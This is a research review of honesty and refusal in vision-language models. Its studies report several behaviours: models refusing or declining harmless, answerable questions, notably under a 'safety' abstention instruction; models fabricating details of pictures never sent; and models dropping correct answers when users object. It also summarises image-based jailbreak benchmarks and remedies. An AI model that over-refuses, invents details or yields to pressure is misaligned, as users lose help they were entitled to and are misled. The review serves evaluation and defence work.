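Prediction 5 is that honesty about written facts survives under the same conditions as text refusals, but that text training gives the model no habit of being honest about pictures. The evidence on honesty is more limited than the evidence on refusals. The main before-and-after comparison dates from 2023, and most tests of honesty about pictures don't include the original text model.

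| Behaviour | What text training could teach | What it could not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Answering written questions truthfully | all of it | nothing is missing |
| Admitting that the picture is absent or lacks the answer | saying that a passage lacks the answer, or that the model can't see images | checking a picture for the answer |
| Keeping a correct reading when the user disagrees | standing by a written fact | how far to trust its own reading of a picture |

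### Written questions

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sight Beyond Text*, applied LLaVA's recipe to six text models. They then removed the encoder and projector and gave the language weights TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the multiple-choice scores for the four larger models:

| Text model | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
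| LLaMA | 34.1% | 35.8% | not reported |
| Vicuna, made from LLaMA | 47.0% | 35.8% | not reported |
| Llama 2 | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2 Chat, made from Llama 2 | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |

The paper's subtitle says that multimodal training enhances truthfulness, but the two models that had already gone through instruction or safety training got worse on this test under full fine-tuning. Vicuna ended up level with LLaMA, as if it had lost everything its earlier training had added here. It still did better on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, scoring 44.0% against 27.7% for the fine-tuned LLaMA.

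Tu and colleagues also ran a control that the refusal studies lacked. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 models on the same instructions and answers without the pictures. The results were similar, with the pictures adding 2.5 points on average across the truthfulness and ethics tests. The effect on truthfulness therefore seems to come mostly from the text of the training examples.

TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, which isn't quite honesty. Calibration comes closer, because it compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence:

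calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b holds n_b of the N answers. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave Vicuna 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B identical exam questions without an image. Accuracy was 53.9% for Vicuna and 39.8% for LLaVA, and the calibration error was 0.20 and 0.42. If both models were overconfident in every group, their average confidence was about 74% and 82%, so LLaVA was more confident while being right less often.

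The size of this effect is doubtful. Tu and colleagues found that Vicuna lost only 3 points on MMLU, and Lee and colleagues found no average loss on general tests for Llama-2 Chat. With two other ways of estimating confidence, the error rose only from 0.07 to 0.12 and from 0.09 to 0.16. Kim and colleagues also used 2,000 questions of the same kind to train a small module that feeds imagined image tokens to LLaVA. This raised accuracy to 62% with LLaVA's weights frozen. LLaVA therefore still had much of the knowledge and may have been handling the question format badly.

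These losses can't occur with a frozen backbone. *NVLM* (2024) reports no loss of text performance in Meta's Llama 3-V, whose backbone was frozen, though it tested knowledge, mathematics and coding but not honesty.

### Do truth signals carry over?

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that large text models represent the truth of a statement along a direction in their hidden states. One could train a probe for that direction on text and apply it, unchanged, to statements about pictures, but nobody seems to have published that test.

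Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the nearest result in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They studied attention heads, the small units in each layer that move information between positions. For each head, they trained a classifier to tell whether an answer fitted its context, and used the classifier's accuracy as the head's score. Scores in the text models and their vision-language versions correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers scored Vicuna on text and its LLaVA descendants on pictures, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral.

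So the same heads tend to carry the information after fine-tuning. But Choi and colleagues trained new classifiers for each model, so a head could stay informative while encoding truth in a different direction. They did show some practical transfer, because strengthening LLaVA-1.5's heads according to Vicuna's scores cut the share of caption sentences with invented objects from 23.0% to 17.4%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects stayed at about 87%, though.

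They suggest that the signals survive because the most truthful heads lie in the middle and deep layers, which fine-tuning changes less. Their result for LLaVA-1.5 supports this only weakly. Of the top 20 heads, 16 were in layers 10 to 31, but those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so chance alone would put about 14 there.

If a truth probe trained on text failed on pictures, the result would also be hard to interpret, because these probes can fail even on text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but worked well in the middle layers.

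### Poor sight or ignored doubt?

A model that mistakes a wolf for a husky in a blurred photograph has made a perceptual error. The same false statement is dishonest if the model has reason to doubt it but expresses no doubt. The reply alone is often not enough to tell which has happened.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, separated them by replacing each picture with a black one. They measured how much more probable the replacement made statements such as "The image is completely black":

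registration = max over a of [ S(a | black image) − S(a | real image) ]

Here a is one of the statements and S is its average log-probability per token. A score above 1.5 counted as registering the missing picture. They also measured whether the black image changed the model's word probabilities, and whether it then declined or gave an answer anyway. The third column below counts invented answers that passed both of the earlier tests:

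| Model | Invented an answer | Invented one despite both signs | Declined despite being able to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 4.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 76.4% | 48.0% | 16.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 71.8% | 8.1% |

(The last column, like the third, includes only cases that passed both tests.)

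The nine models in the main comparison invented answers despite both signs in 28.1% of cases. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.9% because its scoring rule counted thousands of plain refusals as invented answers.

The 28.1% is the best available evidence of ignored doubt, but Hong and Quan don't claim that the models use the registered signal when choosing an answer. A black frame is also far easier to detect than a missing detail, and some questions have a sensible answer without any picture.

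Qwen3-VL shows that a vision-language model can learn to decline to answer. Neither age nor size explains the differences between models. LLaVA-NeXT did better than several newer models, and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 invented answers in 45.8% of cases, far less often than the larger Llama 3.2 model.

### Pictures that lack the answer

In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying pictures. Some were about why something had happened, some included assumptions that the picture contradicted, and others were vague or subjective. On average, the models declined to answer or expressed uncertainty only 21.3% of the time.

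That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models tried to answer it, which removed many questions that models handle well. About a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the connectedness of living things. Most models very rarely declined to answer these, but offering an interpretation isn't dishonest if the model presents it as one.

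Llama-3.2-90B-Vision had the highest rate, at 55.3%, yet it was among the worst models on Hong and Quan's black images. How often a model declines one kind of unanswerable question is evidently a poor guide to how often it declines another.

Degrading the picture should make an honest model more cautious. Zhu and colleagues tested five models and found that adding noise generally made them decline to answer less often, while lowering contrast had mixed effects. A model can also report what is usual instead of what the picture shows. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used pictures of objects with an essential part removed, and found that models often reported the part as still there. Poor perception could explain this, but some models also rejected an external tool's correct report, even though it gave them an explicit reason for doubt.

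Supervised training on examples of honest replies raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer on the benchmark from 28.9% to 98.9%, and lowered its score on a general test by only 1 point. But a judge's score for the reasons it gave fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, so the model may have learned the form of an honest reply without learning to check what was missing.

### Pictures that were never sent

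A text model can truthfully say that it can't see images. If its backbone stays frozen when a developer attaches an encoder, it will give the same reply, even though the whole system can now see them. Multimodal fine-tuning could replace this reply with a better one, such as a request for the missing file, or it could teach the model to assume that every question comes with a picture.

The second outcome seems common. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the absent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

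When a model describes a picture that doesn't exist, poor vision can't be the explanation. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any images. Its diagnoses varied between runs and included melanoma and heart attacks. An evaluator can treat this variation as a sign that the model had little basis for any single answer, however certain each reply sounded.

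When the researchers told a model that it had no image and should guess, its accuracy fell markedly, which they suggest was because it had become more conservative. So the wording of the request affects whether the model becomes cautious when the picture is missing. The researchers didn't test the text backbones, so we can't tell from these results whether the models had lost an earlier habit of admitting that they couldn't see an image.

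### When the user disagrees

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, gave models the same facts as a picture or as a description. They then added a mild opinion, such as a wrong answer followed by "but I'm really not sure". The table shows how often the reply changed:

| Model | Picture | Description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| InternVL2-76B | 13.1% | 0.1% |
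| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 7.5% |

This fits prediction 5, but the measure counts every change, including when the user corrected a wrong answer. Most of the models made more mistakes with pictures at first, so they had more to correct. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because its starting scores were close, at 677 out of 800 for pictures and 690 for descriptions. It still changed its answer more often with pictures.

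Some yielding is reasonable when the user may see the picture better than the model does. On a wider set of questions, Qwen2-VL-7B gave up a correct answer in 13.0% of cases where the user was wrong, and corrected itself in 34.4% of cases where it was wrong and the user was right. Lowering the pictures' resolution raised the rate of changed answers by up to about 4 points, which suggests that poorer perception explains a little of the yielding.

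Simple training against yielding cut wrongly abandoned answers to 0.6%, but it also cut useful corrections to 6.2%. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that such training makes models stubborn. An honesty test therefore needs to include both correct and incorrect objections from users.

Newer work shows that models still yield when users disagree, but it doesn't repeat the matched comparison. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026), users disputed models' moral judgements about pictures without giving new evidence. Average yielding rates were 33.5% to 42.9% for open models and 7.3% to 16.4% for proprietary ones.

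It also helps to record the model's description of the picture before and after the pressure. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three football players, then answered two after a wrong hint. If a model still describes three players but answers two, its answer contradicts its own description. If the description changes as well, the cause is harder to identify. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures shifts in the reasoning separately from the final answer, because the two don't always change together.

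### Declining to say what the picture shows

A model can also mislead by claiming not to know. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models harmless questions about pictures, with and without a "safety" instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B declined none of the questions without the instruction and 28% to 56% with it, depending on the test. With the instruction, Phi-3-Vision declined 36% to 44%, and LLaVA-1.6 declined only 3% to 13%.

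To see whether the picture still mattered, they corrupted it and measured the change in the score of the first word of the reply:

V = score with the original picture − score with the corrupted picture

The picture still influenced the score when the model declined. In those cases the word was the start of a refusal, so this shows only that the picture affected the decision to decline. The same would happen if the model had found the picture unclear.

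Their intervention is more informative. They computed a direction from the model's own declined and answered questions, then subtracted it from the hidden states. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results under the safety instruction were:

| Test | Declined, before and after | Change in right answers | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 32% → 9% | +18 points | +5 points |
| GQA | 28% → 5% | +10 points | +13 points |
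| POPE | 56% → 1% | +27 points | +30 points |

Most of the answers that the intervention recovered on VQA-v2 were correct, so the model had been declining questions it could answer. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, the recovered answers were no more accurate than chance. Either the model had been declining questions it couldn't answer, or the intervention had made it less accurate.

Hong and Quan's results suggest that the safety instruction does some damage. Without any intervention, the same model answered at least 79.5% of POPE questions correctly in their test. Under the instruction, it answered 41% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and declined the other 56%. If the two samples were about equally hard, it could have correctly answered at least 35 of those 56 percentage points. The instruction did make the model selective, since 93% of the answers it still gave were right, but it also made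 the model withhold many correct answers.

Whether such a refusal misleads depends on its wording. "I won't answer that" makes no false claim about the picture. "Not visible" is false if the object is in plain view, and a blind user who had asked about an approaching car might act on it. "I cannot determine this from the image" may be fair by the strict standard in the instruction, but the user may never have seen that instruction and will probably conclude that the photograph is inadequate. A better reply would give the likely answer and say how uncertain it is, or say that a rule requires more certainty than the model has.

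### The verdict on prediction 5

The part of the claim about written facts has reasonable support. A frozen backbone must give the same answers to text questions as before, and full fine-tuning lowered truthfulness in both of the larger models that had earlier instruction or safety training. But nobody seems to have linked those losses to changes in particular layers, and some base models became more truthful, which shows that fine-tuning can also teach truthfulness. The direct comparisons all use text models from 2023.

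The half about pictures fits the evidence but remains largely untested. Models often invent details and give in more easily about pictures than about text, but the tests that found this don't show whether the original text model had a habit that could have carried over. Running the experiment with the car outside the frame on a model in which only the projector was trained would test this directly. Until someone runs it, a text model's honesty is a poor predictor of how its vision-language version will handle a missing detail, and Qwen3-VL's results suggest that later training matters more.

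## Choose a way to keep or restore refusals

A developer can protect refusals while training the projector, during or after multimodal fine-tuning, or at run time by adjusting the finished model's hidden states. Only the model's builder can use the early methods, but the run-time ones work on any model whose weights are available. If a remedy helps with some requests and not others, that pattern suggests what caused the loss of refusals.

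### While training the projector

Yang and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between image tokens and text tokens to the projector's caption loss L₁:

L = L₁ + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

Here vₐ is one of the m image tokens, t_b is one of the caption's n word vectors, and α keeps the penalty about as large as the caption loss. The method uses no safety data and adds about 5% to the training time. The double sum has a simpler form:

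(1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖² = (1/m) Σₐ ‖vₐ − t̄‖² + constant

where t̄ is the average of the caption's word vectors. So the penalty pulls every image token towards the same point. That makes image tokens more like text in general, but only the caption loss keeps a patch of dog different from a patch of grass.

The results fit this description. LLaVA-1.5 improved most on requests whose harm was in the text, with the 16.3-point fall described earlier, but its result on FigStep barely changed. Its average unsafe rate across seven tests fell only from 50.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna, given text alone, averaged 12.4%, so the penalty closed about 15% of the gap between the two models. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary visual tests fell by about a point.

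Timing matters with this method. When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty during fine-tuning instead, the model could stop producing useful output altogether.

Xu and colleagues matched each picture to its own caption, and did so at every layer. In their caption-guided training, the model reads a similar text retrieved from a large collection, then the picture, then the instruction. The extra loss is

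L_guide = Σⱼ { −cos(Īⱼ, C̄ⱼ) + log[1 + exp(cos(R̄ⱼ, C̄ⱼ) − cos(Īⱼ, C̄ⱼ))] }

For each layer j, Ī, C̄ and R̄ are the average hidden states of the image tokens, a generated caption and the retrieved text. The first term brings Ī closer to C̄. The second penalises the model when R̄ is closer to C̄ than Ī is.

The resulting model gave safe replies to between 9% and 31% of toxic pictures, depending on the category, compared with 2% or less for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same Mistral backbone. These rates are low partly because Mistral itself gave safe replies to only 12% to 52% of the equivalent captions. Caption-guided training carried over between 53% and 77% of Mistral's safe behaviour to pictures, compared with less than 5% for LLaVA-1.6. The model scored about the same on general visual tests as LLaVA-1.5 rebuilt on Mistral.

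This is decent evidence that a poor match between pictures and their captions causes some of the missing refusals. But the retrieval collection included 5,000 toxic texts, so a toxic picture could bring a toxic text with it, and the model may have been refusing the text rather than the picture. Xu and colleagues found that their model still beat LLaVA-1.5 without the retrieved text, but by a smaller margin. A drawback of the method is that it needs a caption for every training picture and a full training run, for which they used 64 GPUs.

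### During or after fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training using the same recipe. Llama-2 Chat had already had preference training, so they used Tulu 2 to see the effect of that training separately. Most of the image attacks are requests whose harmful content is in the picture.

| Model and safety training | Text attack success | Image attack success | Harmless XSTest refused | Visual accuracy |
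|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat with vision, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Safety tuning afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Tulu 2 with vision, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| Text-only preference training | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| Multimodal preference training | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

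Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning stopped almost all the image attacks without reducing accuracy, but it barely helped against text attacks. The examples came from VLGuard, in which every conversation includes a picture, so the model may have learned to refuse harmful requests mainly when a picture is present. The model still failed 39.5% of the time on SIUO, where the picture and the text are each harmless alone.

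Safety tuning afterwards used the same VLGuard examples on their own, and it also restored refusals of harmful text prompts. Llama-2 Chat's over-refusal rate was then 73.2%, close to the 68.0% that Lee and colleagues measured for the original model. The increase was much clearer for Vicuna, whose rate was 27.3% before an encoder was attached and 92.8% after safety tuning.

The loss of visual accuracy is also odd. Nearly all of it comes from one test, MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. The model was probably refusing or answering in a form the scorer didn't accept, rather than failing to understand the images.

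Text-only preference training cut the success rate of text attacks by 24 points and that of image attacks by less than 5. If refusals had only weakened in general, strengthening them in text should have helped more against image attacks. Training on multimodal preferences reduced both, and it reduced text attacks more than text-only training did. The two datasets differ in more than the presence of images, so the images may not explain the larger drop in text attacks. Multimodal preference training was the slowest option, taking about 18 hours on four GPUs, compared with one hour for safety tuning.

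#### Merging two models

Lee and colleagues' preferred remedy averages the weights of two models. One is the safety-tuned model from the table. The other is the same vision-language model after further training on ordinary conversations about pictures:

θ = 0.4 · θ_safe + 0.6 · θ_chat

The merged model had a text attack success rate of 0.3%, an image attack success rate of 0.7% and a visual accuracy of 61.6%. Both parents started from the same weights θ₀, so the formula is equivalent to

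θ = θ₀ + 0.4 · (θ_safe − θ₀) + 0.6 · (θ_chat − θ₀)

The merged model received 40% of the safety update and lost none of the measured safety, so the full update was evidently much larger than it needed to be. A simpler control would apply 40% of the safety update without the conversational model, to see whether that model contributes anything.

For Vicuna, merging reduced over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to the untreated vision-language model's 25.3%, with attack success rates near 1%. But the merged model's visual accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 61.1% for the untreated model. Lee and colleagues also chose the 4:6 ratio using the same tests on which they report results, which probably makes the results slightly better than they would be on new tests. Someone trying this on another model should expect to search for the ratio again.

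They argue that safety tuning and visual training change the model in different directions, because safety tuning changed the hidden states for harmful questions much more than conversational training did. This is weak evidence, because a model about to refuse will have different late hidden states from one about to answer, however the two kinds of training are related.

### Do the training examples need to be harmful?

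Collecting harmful pictures and writing good refusals is slow, unpleasant work, and *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* tests which parts of it matter. Wang and colleagues altered VLGuard by removing the harmless questions, swapping the pictures for random ones, or replacing each explained refusal with a single stock sentence. They mixed each version with 5,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on the result. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the pictures, fell from 96.4% to below 0.2% with every version. The one clear failure was in a newer LLaVA built on Llama 3, where training with random pictures left the attack success rate on FigStep at 38.4%.

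They then removed all the harmful content, using the 2,000 medical questions with refusals attached described in the section on text-only requests. Attack success fell to 5.6% on MM-SafetyBench and 0.2% on FigStep. Results were similar for three other models.

Refusals made up 2,000 of the 7,000 training examples, or 28.6%. A model that couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones would have learned to refuse about that share of all requests. The trained model instead refused almost all the attacks and answered most harmless questions, so it must already have been able to tell them apart.

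But these attacks also have an unusual format, with headings and numbered lists printed in a picture, and the model might have learned to refuse anything unusual. Testing harmless requests in the same format would settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so. They also trained the model to produce a refusal phrase, then scored attacks by searching for phrases of that kind.

The side effects show that the model learned some superficial cues. The medical examples include many requests to describe a picture, and the fine-tuned model refused 11.6% of one set of harmless questions, compared with 1.0% after training on VLGuard.

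Harmful examples seem to matter more when refusals are a small share of the training data. Wang and colleagues also added refusals of harmless questions to the main fine-tuning run, at 2% and 5% of the data. MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded about 60% of the time and FigStep attacks more than 99%. VLGuard has only about 2,000 conversations, roughly 0.3% of a normal LLaVA run, yet Lee and colleagues found that mixing it in stopped FigStep completely. The two studies used different judges, but the judges didn't differ enough to explain the gap. Harmful examples may work better because they teach the model what to refuse, while refusals of harmless questions can only teach it to refuse more often. That effect may have been weak in Wang and colleagues' two runs because helpful answers still far outnumbered the roughly 13,000 and 33,000 refusals.

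The ordinary examples matter too, because they reduce over-refusal. LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 48.0% of harmless XSTest prompts after tuning on VLGuard alone, but 22.8% after tuning on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. Attack success was close to zero in both cases. Lee and colleagues tuned on VLGuard alone, which probably explains some of the over-refusal they found.

This evidence favours the view that many of these models can recognise harm in a picture but have learned to answer anyway. It fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' view that the picture's meaning never reaches the refusal mechanism in a usable form. Both views could be right about different requests. FigStep and much of MM-SafetyBench put harmful words in the picture, and models handle harmful words better than harmful scenes. Mixing in safety examples helped least on SIUO, where the model has to work out the danger.

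### At run time

Three methods change hidden states while the model reads a request. They look similar on paper but correct different things.

Liu, Shang and colleagues undo the shift that any picture causes. They take the same request without a picture and with a meaningless one, and add the difference to the hidden state h of the real request:

h* = h + α · (h_text − h_blank)

On VLSafe, which uses harmless photographs, this method cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15% with the difference computed separately for each request, and to 5.41% with one stored direction for all requests. ScienceQA accuracy fell by about 2 points. Values of α above 1 made the model too cautious to be useful, and at α = 2 its replies began to break down.

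If the input picture is itself blank and α is 1, then h equals h_blank and the formula returns h_text exactly. The correction is therefore guaranteed to work on blank images, but it also worked on photographs, where success was not guaranteed. That is good evidence that the common shift causes most of the loss in LLaVA when the harm is in the text.

There is no reason to expect this method to work when the harm is in the picture, because h_text contains no information about the picture. Yang and colleagues found this weakness when they tried the stored-direction version on their own tests. Attack success fell by 15 points on harmful text with related photographs but rose from 59.0% to 62.8% on FigStep. The average improvement was only 5.2 points, far short of the headline result.

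Zou and colleagues compare the request with a captioned version and correct only the part of the difference that concerns safety. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing from harmful text towards harmless text, then

h* = h − [(h − h_caption) · u] u

Taking the dot product of both sides with u gives h* · u = h_caption · u. The corrected request therefore has the same position as its caption on the scale from harmful to harmless, and everything else about the picture is unchanged. The caption also gives the model information about harm in the picture, which a blank image can't do. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the success rate of FigStep attacks fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. For attacks with words printed in MM-SafetyBench pictures, it fell from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% for the same requests in text.

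This helps explain how the method can work in LLaVA, where even a newly trained probe could barely separate harmful from harmless image requests. The correction gets information about the harm from the caption, so it doesn't need to find that information in the picture's own hidden states. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether those states contained it.

This correction requires a caption for every picture and another pass through the model. The caption can miss things, but the model still sees the original picture when it answers. An earlier method, ECSO, has the model check its own reply and, if the reply seems unsafe, answer again from a caption instead of the picture. In Zou and colleagues' tests, ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended visual questions, from 30.5 to 25.4, while their correction lowered it to 30.4.

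D'Incà and colleagues need neither a caption nor any harmful pictures. They compute the refusal direction from text, written here as d̂ with length 1, and the average hidden state c for plain coloured pictures. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their method is

h* = h + r · d̂ if (h − c) · d̂ > 0, and h* = h otherwise

r is the distance from the request, after subtracting c, to the nearer of the average accepted text and the average refused text. So the method checks whether a request leans further towards refusal than a coloured square does and, if so, pushes it further in that direction. It makes this change in the prompt and the first word of the reply, at a layer chosen using mostly text.

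These are the results on newer models, for captioning unsafe and safe pictures and for MMMU, an exam with pictures:

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
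| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

The most striking case is Molmo2, which almost never refused unsafe pictures until a direction taken entirely from text made it refuse two-thirds of them and only 7% of safe ones. The model already had the information it needed to tell the two apart but wasn't using it to refuse. Refusal rates for jailbreaks in HADES also rose in all five models, to between 59% and 99.5%.

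Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its exam score, even though it refused hardly any safe pictures in the captioning test. A developer who checked over-refusal only with ordinary photographs would have missed the loss. As with Xu and colleagues' pictures, it is also debatable how many unsafe pictures a model should refuse to caption.

### When the model already refuses too much

Most of these remedies date from when adding a picture made models refuse less. But a blank canvas made Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more, and a remedy that simply adds refusals would make that worse.

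In the earlier example, adding a picture raised the score of the question about sharpening a kitchen knife from 0.20 to 0.55, just past the refusal threshold of 0.5. A correction designed for LLaVA would add another 0.35, raising it to 0.90. With the same picture and correction, a question that scored 0 in text would reach 0.70 and be refused. If the developer instead measures the shift on this model and subtracts it, the knife question returns to 0.20 and the model answers it.

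| Method | What happens if pictures already push towards refusal |
|---|---|
| Liu, Shang and colleagues' shift correction | reduces refusals, if measured on this model |
| Zou and colleagues' caption-based correction | returns each request to its caption's position |
| D'Incà and colleagues' steering | can only add refusals |
| Safety examples consisting mostly of refusals | probably adds refusals |

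The first two rows follow from the formulas, which work in either direction, but neither group tested a model of this kind, so the idea needs checking. Liu, Shang and colleagues' stored direction needs particular care because they extract it with principal component analysis, which finds an axis but not which way to move along it. Undoing the shift would also remove its benefits. A perfect correction would raise Claude's attack success rate from 0% back to 18%.

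D'Incà and colleagues subtract the coloured pictures' average before deciding whether to act. Without that step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures. But a borderline harmless request can still lean further towards refusal than a coloured picture does, and the strength of the push it then receives doesn't depend much on how far it leans. They tested harmless captions and exam questions, but not borderline requests such as how to kill a Python process. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in older models steered to refuse certain school subjects. Without a mechanism to protect permitted subjects, the model also refused 97% of questions about those, compared with 0.5% when the mechanism was used.

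Defensive prompts, which tell the model to check the image for danger, have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues found that one such prompt moved both harmless and harmful requests towards "unsafe" in most layers. A prompt may still be the only option for users of a hosted model.

### Which failure calls for which remedy

The four test conditions and their controls give a sensible order for the methods. Any retraining should come first, because it changes the hidden states and makes previously stored directions outdated.

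1. **Text-only refusals have fallen.** The cause is in the weights, and corrections based on a picture's shift can't help when there is no picture. The cheapest fix may be to send text-only requests to the original text model, or to switch off the LoRA matrices for them if the developers used LoRA. Otherwise, use safety tuning that includes text-only requests and plenty of ordinary examples, then try merging if the result is too cautious. Layer freezing helps a little but requires repeating the fine-tuning. Afterwards, repeat the text tests with borderline harmless prompts, and check visual accuracy.

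2. **A blank image lowers refusals further.** Measure the shift on this model and correct it. If the projector is still in training, the distance penalty is cheap enough to try. Afterwards, test several values of α on harmless borderline requests with a picture, and use real photographs as well as blank images.

3. **A blank image causes over-refusal.** Don't add more refusals. Try the shift correction in the opposite direction, or fine-tune on helpful answers to borderline requests with pictures, so that a picture stops being a cue for refusing. Afterwards, measure the attack success rate again, since some of the lost caution was useful.

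4. **The model fails as soon as the caption and the question are separate.** The encoder isn't to blame, and bringing pictures closer to text won't help. Training on harmful combinations is the better choice, with harmless combinations to limit over-refusal. Afterwards, use new kinds of combination, because a model can memorise the old ones.

5. **Only the picture version fails.** Use multimodal safety examples, and include harmful scenes as well as harmful words. If training isn't possible, try the caption-based correction or steering. Caption-guided training is worth considering for the next version of the model. Afterwards, test text-only requests again, because mixed-in picture examples left most text attacks working, and ask for harmless descriptions.

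6. **Optimised images succeed.** A vision encoder trained to resist small changes to its input is the more direct defence. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one such encoder reduced these attacks on LLaVA from 59.1% to 44.2%, and combining it with their distance penalty brought them down to 29.1%. Afterwards, optimise new images against the repaired model, because the old ones may fail only because the model has changed.

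After each of these repairs, the evaluator should separately check that the model is still honest about what it can see. The studies mostly measured refusals and general accuracy, which wouldn't show whether a model had started saying it can't see something in plain view. Training that pairs harmless pictures with refusals risks causing this. The evaluator should ask again about visible details, missing details and pictures that were never sent, and should count a safety refusal as a failure in all three cases.
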